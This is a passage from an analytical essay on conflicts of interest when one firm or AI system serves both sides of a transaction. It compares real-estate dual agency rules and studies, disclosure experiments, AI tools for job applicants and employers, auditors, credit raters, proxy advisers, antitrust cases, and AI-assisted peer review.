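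Part of this problem exists without dual agency. An agent who acts only for Ruth earns $250 for getting her another $10,000, so a quick sale may be worth more to the agent than a higher price. *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Han and Hong, 2015) cites earlier research which found that agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more.

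When one agent acts for the buyer and a colleague acts for the seller, their firm gets both halves of the commission. Han and Hong report that firms often pay agents a bonus for such in-house sales. Listing agents can also make in-house sales more likely. Inman (2019) describes a study in which Li and Waller examined 313,192 listings and found evidence that some agents offered outside agents a smaller share of the commission or left details out of the listing.

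### What a dual agent can no longer do

Illinois allows dual agency if every client gives informed written consent. Under the consent form in the Illinois General Assembly's *Dual agency*, a dual agent may explain terms, arrange inspections and show both clients what comparable homes sold for. But the agent may not recommend a price for the buyer to offer or the seller to accept. Without permission, the agent may not reveal how much the buyer would pay or how little the seller would take.

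These limits spare the agent the lawyer's dilemma between candour and confidentiality by removing much of the advice the agent could give. Ruth's agent could show her what her neighbours' houses sold for but couldn't tell her whether to hold out for $410,000. The agent could still influence her decision by choosing which sales to show.

### Four legal answers

Illinois requires disclosure and lets the clients decide whether the agent may act for both sides. They receive the consent form when they first sign up with the agent, usually before anyone knows who the other party will be, and confirm their consent when they sign an offer or contract. By then the seller has a buyer waiting and could lose the sale by refusing.

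The Canadian province of British Columbia has banned dual agency since June 2018, even when clients consent to it, except in remote areas with too few agents. Its regulator, now called BCFSA, said in *New real estate rules protecting home buyers and sellers come into force* that clients needed an agent with undivided loyalty. The ban also covers an agent who represents two buyers competing for the same home. When a conflict arises, an agent may be able to keep one client and release the other, who must then find another agent or go without one.

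BCREA, the province's association of estate agents, objected in *Connections* (2018) that the ban would limit consumers' choice and harm small communities. The exception for remote areas addresses the concern about small communities, but BCFSA's *Use of Dual Agency Exemption* tells agents to look first for another agent nearby. According to Straw Homes, a local brokerage, the regulator received only one exemption form in the first seven and a half months.

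A firm in British Columbia can still serve both sides by designating a separate agent for each client. Each agent owes loyalty to one client and must keep that client's secrets from colleagues. BCFSA's *Agency Information* says that members of a team that shares confidential information can't be designated agents for opposite sides. Small firms with one office or filing system often don't use designated agents, because they can't realistically keep clients' information separate. The arrangement is much more permissive than the rule for law firms, which usually treats one lawyer's conflict as the whole firm's. It also leaves a conflict for the broker who supervises both agents, who in Pennsylvania is still a dual agent.

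Florida also forbids an agent to owe full loyalty to both sides, even if both know about it. The Florida Senate's *Authorized brokerage relationships* (2025) presumes that every agent is a "transaction broker" unless a written agreement says otherwise. A transaction broker owes both parties honesty, skill and limited confidentiality, but does not represent either against the other. An agent who starts out loyal to Ruth can become a transaction broker if she consents in writing. By then the agent may already know her lowest price, and must keep it secret but can no longer push for a higher price on her behalf. Florida therefore still lets one agent handle both sides of a sale, but with more limited duties to each.

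### What happened to prices

*The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) compared about 2,000 home sales in Hawaii from before a disclosure law with about 2,000 from after it. The law required agents to tell both parties in writing when one firm represented both. The researchers used a hedonic model, a regression that estimates how much each feature of a home adds to its price, to compare similar homes. Dual agency lowered the sale price by 8.0% before the law and by 1.4% after it. On a $400,000 house, the loss would be $32,000 before the law and $5,600 after. Homes sold through dual agency also spent about 8% less time on the market in both periods.

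The law may not have caused this change. The study dates the law to 1984, but an introduction to a reprint of Reilly's *Consultant’s Legislative Report on Agency Relationships* (1985) says Hawaii's disclosure rules took effect in July 1987. If the researchers divided the sales at 1984, some sales in the later group may have happened before disclosure became mandatory. Other changes in the market could also have reduced the discount.

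Later studies found little or no average effect on price. Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2014), in *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, examined 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, from 2004 to 2007 and found no average effect. They also cite a working paper by Xie (2012), which found no price effect in Indiana but faster sales.

Agents who act for both sides can harm clients even when the average sale price doesn't change. For example, an agent might persuade one buyer to pay $10,000 too much and pressure another client into selling for $10,000 too little. Kadiyali and colleagues found signs of both kinds of harm. Some agents seemed to set a higher asking price because they expected one of the firm's own buyers to accept it, while others seemed to push sellers to take less. The researchers judged the overall distortion mild and found little evidence that banning the practice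 would make people better off.

Designated agency, which gives each client a separate agent from the same firm, may change less than lawmakers assume. *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, an earlier version of the paper by Kadiyali and colleagues, found little difference between sales with one agent and sales with two agents from the same firm. Agents also told the researchers that firms often hold regular meetings to match their own buyers with their own listings.

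### Steering and good matches

Buyers can also lose by ending up with the wrong house, which studies of price don't measure. In a 2016 study in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Han and Hong estimated how often this happens. They used more than 200,000 sales between 2001 and 2009 in part of a large North American city, where about 20% of sales were in-house. From March 2006, a new law required agents there to explain in writing whom they represented.

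The researchers compared agents who gave their firm a share of each commission with agents who paid a fixed fee and kept the whole commission. Firms that take a share earn more when they handle both sides of a sale, so they have more reason to reward in-house deals. Before the law, agents who shared their commissions were 1.1 percentage points more likely than fixed-fee agents to sell in-house, and 4.2 points more likely when the listing agent offered less than the usual 2.5%. Both differences shrank considerably after the law. If in-house sales had only reflected good matching, telling buyers about the agents' incentives should have made little difference.

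Han and Hong then modelled how much each buyer would have valued homes listed by the agent's own firm and by other firms. They estimated that 64.3% of in-house sales matched the buyer's own preference and that steering probably explained the rest. On those figures, steering accounts for about 7% of all sales (35.7% of the 20% that were in-house). They estimated the law's benefit to buyers at $690 million in the market they studied.

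These estimates depend on the model of what buyers wanted, and the researchers inferred the bonuses because they couldn't observe them. A buyer who found the right house may still have paid too much for it. But most in-house sales seem to have suited the buyer, which gives some support to the claim that serving both sides can improve matching.

### Why the homes may differ

Homes sold through dual agents may differ from other homes in ways that sales records don't show. Suppose sellers in a hurry accept 3% less whoever represents them. If these sellers account for half of dual-agency sales but only a tenth of other sales, dual-agency homes will sell for 1.2% less on average (0.4 × 3%), even if dual agency has no effect on price. That is close to the 1.4% discount found in Hawaii after the law, but far less than the 8.0% found before it.

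The opposite error is also possible, because an unusually attractive house may sell quickly to one of the firm's own buyers at a high price, hiding a loss from poor representation. The records can also misclassify sales, because they don't show whether the "buyer's agent" legally worked for the seller, as was once common. An agent working for the seller tends to raise the price, which could also hide a discount.

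Researchers can reduce the problem by studying homes that sold more than once, since many hidden features of a house stay the same. Han and Hong did this and found similar patterns, but they lost two-thirds of their data and some results were no longer statistically significant. Researchers using this method also can't tell whether the same house had a patient owner the first time and a hurried one the second.

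### Whether disclosure protects clients

The Hawaii study and Han and Hong's study both suggest that disclosure helped. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experimental study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, found that telling clients about an adviser's conflict of interest could make the advice more biased.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, in which 147 students played advisers or clients. Clients guessed the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Clients earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when clients were accurate, but others earned more when clients guessed high. In one group, clients received a note in bold type about this conflict. The jars held an average of $18.16.

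| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, client not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, client told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50. The clients' average guess came close to the true value only because people tended to underestimate the jars' value. Individual guesses were further off, and clients earned less, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

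Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the client to discount their advice.

A second experiment in the dissertation is closer to estate agency. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each client kept the same adviser for all four. Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested $255,394. Clients who were told of the conflict discounted the advice significantly more, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as in the first experiment.

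Disclosure can also put pressure on clients. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which people felt obliged to follow advice they distrusted because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decline quietly. Ruth might find it easier to ignore a chatbot than an estate agent sitting across from her.

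Other researchers have found that disclosure works under some conditions. Cain and Banker report that Koch and Schmidt found it reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build reputations, and that Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Sah argued that disclosure can remind professionals to put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. For example, some advisers knew the true value lay in a narrow range and gave an answer outside it. Estate agents and doctors usually work with more uncertainty, so a biased adviser can plausibly claim, and may sincerely believe, that the advice was good.

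*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. It still found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and it suggests that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

The experiments and the housing studies may have reached different results because a home buyer who learns of a conflict can keep looking or hire someone else, whereas Cain's clients had one adviser and little information of their own. Disclosure may help mainly when people can respond by leaving. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits Han and Hong's finding that in-house sales fell after the 2006 law.

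### From selling houses to ranking people

Each of the main ways Ruth and the haulage company might share a system has a closest match in the rules for estate agents.

| What they share | Closest rule for estate agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One model in separate accounts | Designated agents | Each conversation serves one side and has its own information |
| Two products of one vendor | Designated agents under one supervising broker | The products can be separate, but the vendor still has both customers |
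| One platform with both sides' data | British Columbia's rule for teams | People or products that share secrets can't count as separate agents |
| One agent for both | A ban, or Florida's transaction broker | The agent can't be fully loyal to either side |

The comparison works best for Ruth's later salary negotiation because, like a house sale, it has two known parties, one who wants a higher price and one who wants a lower one. An assistant serving both could follow the Illinois rules by showing them the same pay data and not recommending a figure.

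Her original application is different because the screening model's job is to rank people. Illinois stops a dual agent from recommending a price, but a rule that stopped a shared system from recommending whom to interview would eliminate the whole service. Taking no side can make a transaction broker fair, but it isn't enough for an AI judge, which can still overrate writing that resembles its own.

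The losses also fall on different people. A bad house price makes one client lose money to the other, while a bad ranking makes one applicant lose a place on the shortlist to another. The company usually loses as well, because it wants the best bookkeeper and gains nothing from underrating Ruth. British Columbia's ban on representing competing buyers is closer to this situation, since one chatbot may help dozens of applicants for the same post. Treating each conversation as a designated agent would protect each applicant's secrets, but it wouldn't correct the mistakes that the conversations share with the judge.

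Disclosure also has a drawback in hiring that it doesn't have in a house sale. If the company tells applicants which model it will use to evaluate them, they will know which one to test their résumés on.

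## Firms paid by both sides

A vendor that sells AI to both applicants and evaluators can earn from both sides of thousands of evaluations, whereas an estate agent who acts for both sides earns an extra half-commission on one house. The vendor also sells more when each side feels it needs help to keep up with the other. But it can lose evaluators as customers if they stop trusting its judgments.

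### How an escalation pays

Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers are looking for work and 100 companies have one vacancy each. Each bookkeeper sends ten applications, so each company receives 100 and reads them by hand. A vendor then offers bookkeepers a $20 tool that writes applications quickly. They all buy it and send 30 applications each. Each company now receives 300 and pays the same vendor $200 to screen them.

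| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per vacancy | 100 | 300 |
| Bookkeepers hired | 100 | 100 |
| Each bookkeeper's chance of a job | 10% | 10% |
| Bookkeepers' total spending | $0 | $20,000 |
| Companies' total spending | $0 | $20,000 |

The vendor earns $40,000, and the same number of people get jobs. Nobody can easily drop out alone. A bookkeeper who goes back to ten applications while everyone else sends 30 has about a 3% chance of a job, and a company that cancels its screening has 300 applications to read. The bookkeepers are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by buying the tool, whatever the others do, but they would all be better off if nobody bought it.

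The example leaves out any benefit from the tools. If they help bookkeepers find more suitable vacancies, or if the software chooses better than a tired manager would, the $40,000 may be worth paying, but the vendor earns it whether or not hiring improves.

Two separate vendors could earn the same $40,000 between them, so an escalation doesn't require a shared system. Common ownership matters more when someone could stop the escalation. A company that sells only screening might help employers by limiting how many applications each person can send, but a vendor that also sells the writing tool would lose sales by doing so.

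LinkedIn sells subscriptions to job seekers and recruiting software to employers. In October 2026, it announced a new version of its AI agent for recruiters, noting that applications per applicant were up 30% on pre-pandemic levels and that companies were struggling to "cut through the noise". LinkedIn thus uses the increase in applications to promote its product for employers. This doesn't show that its tools for job seekers caused the increase, because according to the same announcement, global hiring was down 30%, and people apply for more jobs when fewer are available.

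### When lost trust costs more

Employers pay for screening because they expect a good shortlist. If a vendor gave its paying applicants higher scores than they deserved, the shortlists would get worse and employers might leave. Favouring those applicants is profitable only if

*G* > *d* × *l* × *V*

where *G* is the extra profit from applicants, *d* is the chance that employers find out, *l* is the share of their business that would then leave, and *V* is the value of all their future business.

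Suppose favouritism would earn the vendor an extra $2 million, employers' future business is worth $50 million, and employers have a 10% chance of finding out. If they would then withdraw half of that business, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the vendor does better by scoring fairly. If they would withdraw only a quarter, the expected loss is $1.25 million, so favouritism is more profitable.

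In hiring, employers may have little chance of discovering the software's mistakes. The haulage company sees how well its new bookkeeper works, but it never sees how the applicants its software rejected would have done. Employers who do discover mistakes may have no better alternative, since other vendors' models may make the same ones. The need to keep customers' trust restrains a vendor more when customers test the software on candidates they already know, or are large enough to build their own software.

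The developer of a general-purpose model has little to gain from favouritism, but it also has little reason to pay to remove a bias its customers haven't noticed.

Fear of losing trust discourages these firms from favouring one side much more than it discourages them from escalating the contest. Employers who receive three hundred polished applications may decide they need more of the screening product instead of blaming it.

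### Indeed's tools for job seekers and employers

The jobs site Indeed has an AI agent for each side of hiring. In OpenAI's *How Indeed uses AI to help evolve the job search* (2026), Indeed's chief revenue officer, Maggie Hulce, describes Career Scout as a personal career coach for job seekers and Talent Scout as a tool for employers that automates the most time-consuming parts of recruiting. Both run on OpenAI's API. Indeed works with OpenAI on more than a dozen products in all.

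Hulce says in early testing, Career Scout's users found jobs they were excited about seven times faster and were 38% more likely to get hired. A healthcare company testing Talent Scout filled 45% more hard-to-fill posts in four weeks. She also says results improve "pretty consistently" when both sides use AI.

These are a seller's figures, and Hulce doesn't explain what Indeed compared them with. People who try a career agent early may be more eager to find work than others. Even a fair comparison between users and non-users couldn't show that the whole market had improved. In the example above, the first bookkeeper to buy the writing tool nearly triples her chance of a job, but the companies still hire only 100 people. This fits Wiles and Horton's finding that matching didn't improve when both sides had AI.

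Hulce says that employers set the criteria and make the final decision. She doesn't say whether Talent Scout can draw on what a job seeker tells Career Scout, though she does say that Indeed uses the data it collects to improve matching for both employers and job seekers. There may still be a barrier between the two tools, since an interview about business results could easily leave it out.

Indeed is more specific about what it passes to OpenAI. In February 2026, it launched an app that lets people search its listings within ChatGPT (Garger, 2026, *Indeed Connects More People to Opportunity with Indeed App in ChatGPT*). According to an Indeed help page, users who connect their accounts share their name, general location, profile summary, work experience, education, skills and job preferences with ChatGPT, but not their contact details or application history. This limits what OpenAI learns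 from Indeed, but it does not separate job seekers from employers.

Together, these products make Ruth's situation possible on a well-known service. She could find a vacancy through Indeed's app in ChatGPT, have ChatGPT tailor her résumé to it, and apply on Indeed to an employer that uses Talent Scout. OpenAI's models would be helping both sides. Neither company says which model Talent Scout uses, so it might not be the same one that helped Ruth. OpenAI would earn money from Indeed for both agents, and from Ruth if she subscribed to ChatGPT.

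### OpenAI's own jobs platform

OpenAI has also planned to match workers and employers itself. *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (Simo, 2025) announced the OpenAI Jobs Platform in September 2025. The platform would use AI to connect companies with workers who have AI skills, and would have a separate track for local businesses and governments. OpenAI would also teach AI skills and certify people who had learned them, with a target of 10 million Americans by 2030. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the platform could be ready by mid-2026 (Coacci, 2025, *As AI makes it harder to land a job, OpenAI is building*).

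The platform does not seem to have launched on schedule. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) still called it "upcoming". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention no such platform from early May to the end of October 2026, although they might not cover a service on a separate website.

ChatGPT itself has gained features for both job seekers and employers. Since June 2026, US users have been able to use it to search live listings from Indeed, the freelance site Upwork and other sources, then apply on those sites. It can also tailor a résumé to a particular post and format it for download. In August, OpenAI suggested that paying users could have its agent find people who fit a job description and are open to work by browsing websites, including some where the user has signed in. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the agent searches job seekers' conversations with ChatGPT.

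If the platform launches as Simo described it, OpenAI could teach a candidate, certify her skills and then recommend her to an employer. Each certificate would add to the supply of candidates on its platform, which gives OpenAI some reason to make the test easy. Employers would stop valuing the certificate if too many holders did the work badly, so OpenAI also has a reason to keep the test hard. It has brought in outside organisations, including the testing company ETS, to help with standards. OpenAI does not explain in either of its announcements whether the matching could draw on candidates' private conversations, or how it would keep those conversations from employers.

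### Selling both detection and disguise

The writing-software company QuillBot offers an AI detector, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, and an AI "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to read more like a person's. A teacher might use the detector to check essays. A student could use both tools, humanizing an essay and rechecking it until it passes. If the teacher uses the same detector, the student can see how the essay is likely to score before submitting it.

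Students who write their own essays may also pay to run them through a detector before submitting them, because detectors sometimes flag human writing. Better detection gives students a new reason to disguise their text, and teachers have reason to want better detectors as the disguises improve.

The need to keep teachers' trust could also limit this escalation. A teacher who learns that a company's humanizer regularly evades its own detector has good reason to stop using the detector. But a company that earns most of its money from writers may accept losing a few teachers. Putting the two products in separate departments would stop the detector's designers from sharing its weaknesses with the humanizer's designers, but the company would still earn money from both products.

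### Auditors who also consulted

Long before AI, firms that judged companies also sold them advice. A listed company hires an auditor to check its accounts, and investors rely on the result. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen would have risked both fees by challenging Enron's accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits, and Andersen's business collapsed the following year.

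Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars accounting firms from selling certain services to companies they audit. The eight named categories include bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuation and internal auditing. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. The firm may still sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit.

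After the ban, companies bought much less consulting from their own auditors, and the large accounting firms later rebuilt their consulting businesses with other clients. It is harder to tell whether the ban improved audits, because the same Act also created a new regulator for auditors and made many other changes.

There was also no firm evidence that consulting had corrupted audits in general. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to report earnings just above forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between those fees and whether auditors warned that a client might fail. Congress acted after a disaster, before researchers had agreed on whether consulting harmed audits.

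The ban also left the older conflict in place, because the company whose accounts need checking still pays for the audit. Ruth's application avoids that conflict because the haulage company pays for the screening and wants an accurate score. A conflict like Andersen's would arise only if the screening vendor also sold help to Ruth.

### Credit raters who advised on what they rated

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. The agencies' analysts discussed with the banks how to build a security that would earn triple-A, the top rating. Banks could also run an agency's model themselves and change the mix of loans until the security just passed, much as Ruth could test ten drafts of her résumé on the screening model. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for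 the US government, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

Credit rating agencies depended on investors' trust, because a rating that nobody believed was worth nothing to a bank, but this wasn't enough to keep the ratings accurate. A bank that wanted a higher rating could go to another agency, while many investors had to use the ratings because financial regulations referred to them.

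In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 17g-5(c)(5), which bars a rating agency from rating a security if the agency has recommended how the issuer should structure it, including which assets to put in it. The agency may still explain how it reached a rating, and the issuer may revise the security and resubmit it. For example, an analyst can tell a bank that its security missed triple-A because too many of the loans came from one state, but not which loans to replace them with. The rule stops an agency from judging its own advice, but an issuer can still learn by trial and error what the agency rewards.

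Issuers still pay for most ratings, and there is good evidence that this affects the ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines the 1970s, when Moody's already charged bond issuers but S&P still charged investors. S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P's conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

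This comparison is closer to an experiment than any evidence available on AI vendors, because one agency changed who paid it while the other did not. It suggests that an evaluator's income can influence its verdicts even when it gives no advice and leaks no information, and that banning advice would not remove that influence. It doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

### Proxy advisers who sell to the companies they score

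Proxy advisers most resemble a vendor that sells screening to employers and coaching to applicants. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advises pension funds and other large investors on how to vote on directors, executive pay and other matters at company meetings. It also scores companies' governance. A separate unit, ISS-Corporate, sells advice and software to companies, including models that help them estimate how a pay plan will fare in ISS's tests.

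Investors pay ISS for an honest judgment, as the haulage company pays for an honest score. But a company that fears a bad recommendation has a reason to buy from ISS-Corporate, even if the purchase brings no favours. That reason is stronger if the company believes the purchase might bring favours, and ISS can earn more from that belief without changing any recommendation.

No US law bars ISS from serving both groups. It is a registered investment adviser and owes duties to its investor clients, but it manages the conflict largely through its own policies. It separates the corporate unit's staff from its researchers and tries to keep the researchers from learning which companies are customers. It tells companies that buying services won't earn them better treatment, and investors can find out which companies have bought services.

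An information barrier works only if staff respect it. In 2013, ISS paid a $300,000 penalty to settle an SEC case about an employee who had told an outside firm how more than 100 investors were voting. The outside firm had given the employee meals, tickets to concerts and sports events, and an airline ticket. The leak didn't involve the corporate unit, but it shows that small gifts can be enough to get confidential information out of a company whose business depends on protecting it.

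Competition may do more than internal policies to limit favouritism. Li (2018), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, found that ISS became tougher on managers once a rival, Glass Lewis, covered their companies. Investors could then compare the two firms' recommendations, which made favouritism easier to notice, and could switch to Glass Lewis.

The SEC tried to add a legal duty in 2020 by requiring proxy advisers to disclose conflicts of interest if they wanted to avoid stricter rules. A federal appeals court undercut that approach in July 2025 by ruling that the law on soliciting shareholders' votes doesn't cover advice that investors have asked for. In December 2025, the president ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers again.

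Some investors have acted without waiting for better rules. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for votes at US companies and rely on its own AI system. Political pressure on the advisers may have influenced that choice as much as doubts about their independence. A small pension fund couldn't easily do the same, just as the haulage company couldn't easily build its own screening model.

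### UnitedHealth and its rivals' data

In United States v. UnitedHealth Group (2022), the Justice Department asked a court to stop UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, from buying Change Healthcare. Change's network carries claims from doctors to insurers, including UnitedHealth's rivals. The department argued that UnitedHealth would use the data to copy rivals' plans, and that the rivals would then have less reason to improve them.

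The judge, Carl Nichols, allowed the purchase on condition that UnitedHealth sell a Change product that competed directly with one of its own. In assessing whether UnitedHealth would misuse rivals' data, he relied on its internal barriers, its contracts with customers and its commercial interests. UnitedHealth's Optum division already served rival insurers and held their data, and misusing it would break the company's promises and risk losing those customers. Nichols also noted that no rival insurer had testified that it would innovate less after the merger.

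His reasoning matches the inequality above, because UnitedHealth stood to lose more from Optum's customers than its insurer would gain from the data. The result also depended on the burden of proof, so a barrier that was adequate in the UnitedHealth case could have failed in KPMG's. KPMG had to show that its barrier left no real risk of a leak, whereas the government had to show that UnitedHealth's merger was likely to harm competition.

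### Google's tools for advertisers and publishers

The second case concerned Google, which had run both sides of the market for online advertising for years. When someone opens a web page, software can auction its advertising space in a fraction of a second. Google supplied the tool that many advertisers used to bid, the exchange that held the auction, and the server that publishers used to sell their space. In 2016, a Google executive compared this arrangement to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

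In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in United States v. Google that the company had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products. Publishers needed Google's exchange to reach its large pool of advertisers, and they had to use its server to get full access to the exchange.

Google also used its position in the middle of the auction to outbid rival exchanges. Under a practice called Last Look, its exchange could see their best price before bidding, then win by offering slightly more. Google later ended the practice, but it also stopped publishers from setting higher minimum prices for its exchange than for others. For years it kept about 20% of each sale on the exchange, which the judge treated as a sign that competition was not holding its price down.

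The ruling does not forbid a company from serving both buyers and sellers. The judge found that Google acted illegally to gain and keep its monopolies, but she rejected a further claim about the tools for advertisers. As a remedy, the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its exchange, which would have removed part of its double role.

The main difference between the two cases is whether customers could leave. Nichols expected rival insurers to punish UnitedHealth for misusing their data, so the income UnitedHealth earned from those insurers helped to protect them. Google's publishers put up with terms they disliked because they would have lost too much advertising by leaving. Brinkema also had years of emails and auction rules to examine, while Nichols had to predict how a merged company would behave. A vendor's good behaviour while it still has many competitors may therefore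 be weak evidence of how it will behave once employers and applicants depend on it.

### Which double roles the law bars

Only the rules for auditors and credit rating agencies ban a double role outright, and only for the same client. An auditor may consult for companies it doesn't audit, and a rating agency may not rate a security it helped design. Proxy advisers may legally serve both sides and are left to manage the conflict themselves. UnitedHealth was also allowed to serve both sides under antitrust law, and Google faced antitrust action for abusing its power.

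One reason for the difference is who bears the loss. Ordinary investors rely on audits and ratings that someone else pays for, and they can't easily check them or switch to another auditor or rating agency. ISS's customers are professional investors who choose their adviser and can ask about its conflicts of interest.

Another reason is that firms differ in whether they can do one job without the other. An auditor can check a client's accounts without designing its accounting software, so a ban on doing both does fairly little harm. Change Healthcare couldn't pass claims between doctors and insurers without handling information from both, so a ban would have ended the service.

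Congress and the SEC imposed their bans after Enron and the financial crisis. Proxy advisers have had no comparable disaster, so the lack of a ban on their double role is weak evidence that it is safe.

A vendor that screens applicants for the haulage company and also sells Ruth résumé help for the same vacancy is more like an auditor than Change Healthcare is. It can do either job without the other, and the applicants who lose out didn't choose the vendor. A rule modelled on section 201 would let the vendor coach applicants, except for jobs it also screens for. The same rule would be much harder to apply to a jobs platform, which has to deal with both employers and applicants to match them.

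## Safeguards and what each one fixes

Google and several computer-science conferences already keep help for applicants separate from the evaluation. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives authors private feedback before they submit a paper, and the conferences don't use PAT to review papers. Google has offered it to authors submitting to STOC 2026 (theoretical computer science) and to three machine-learning conferences (ICML 2026, NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027).

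### Private feedback for authors

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, which runs on Google's Gemini models. PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the harder ones and combines the findings. It looks for errors and suggests improvements but doesn't rate the paper. On 26 papers with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs, PAT found 89.7% of the errors, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2%.

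Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues set out the terms for ICLR 2027 in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*. For a week in September 2026, any author with an account on the submission site could have one paper checked, and each paper could go through PAT only once. Reviewers could not see the feedback, and the conference promised not to use PAT in any part of the review. Google promised not to train its models on the papers and to delete them within seven days of the programme's end. Two named employees could open a paper to fix a technical fault, but only with the author's agreement.

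Free access helps authors who can't pay for a good model. The limit of one run stops authors from testing many drafts on PAT and submitting the one that gets the best feedback. Deletion and the ban on training reduce the risk of a leak. Keeping PAT out of the review prevents it from evaluating papers it helped to improve.

Most authors who answered Google's surveys liked PAT, its AI paper assistant, which checked about 4,500 papers at ICML. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad et al.) reports 869 survey responses, in which 92.1% of authors said they would use PAT again and 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Google's own paper gives 90.7% for helpfulness, from 733 responses, so the lower figure is safer to use. Of the respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4% said PAT had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix.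 Of those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments because of the feedback.

At STOC, 92.7% of 124 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, and 11.6% said it had found substantial gaps in their theory. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. For NeurIPS, Andreas and colleagues say only that 54.4% of respondents reported "an improvement in performance", which could refer to the tool or to the paper.

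New experiments and repaired proofs improve the paper itself, not just its score. The surveys can't show how common these improvements are among all users, because authors chose whether to reply and there was no comparison group of similar papers without feedback. Jayaram and colleagues also acknowledge that if AI removes a weak paper's obvious faults, reviewers may have to work harder to see that it is weak.

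The larger gap is that these promises cover PAT but not Gemini. An author can test as many drafts on Gemini as they like, and a reviewer can paste the paper into Gemini and ask for an opinion. A conference rule against AI reviews may not stop the reviewer. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, an AI-detection company, that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues write in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that NeurIPS also kept PAT out of its own experiment with AI-assisted reviewing. This goes further than the other conferences did, but that promise also covers only PAT.

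### Reviewers who use AI

A conference can also limit what AI does on the evaluators' side. AAAI-26 attached AI reviews to 22,977 papers, as reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The reviews were clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The system produced them all in less than a day, for under $1 a paper.

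When the AI review leaves out a score, authors have no number to try to raise. Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey, only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Their answers suggest it complements human review: 46.6% agreed that it found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

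To test the system, Biswas and colleagues put deliberate errors into published papers. It found 63.9% of the errors, while a single prompt to an LLM found 42.9%. Checking for errors is a better use of AI than the automated scores described earlier, which barely changed when researchers damaged a paper's scientific support. However, survey respondents complained that the reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance, and some worried that authors would start writing for the AI. The conference also didn't ensure that its reviews and its authors used AI from different developers. OpenAI was a sponsor and donated the API credits for the reviews, so if authors had used ChatGPT, the same company was probably helping both sides.

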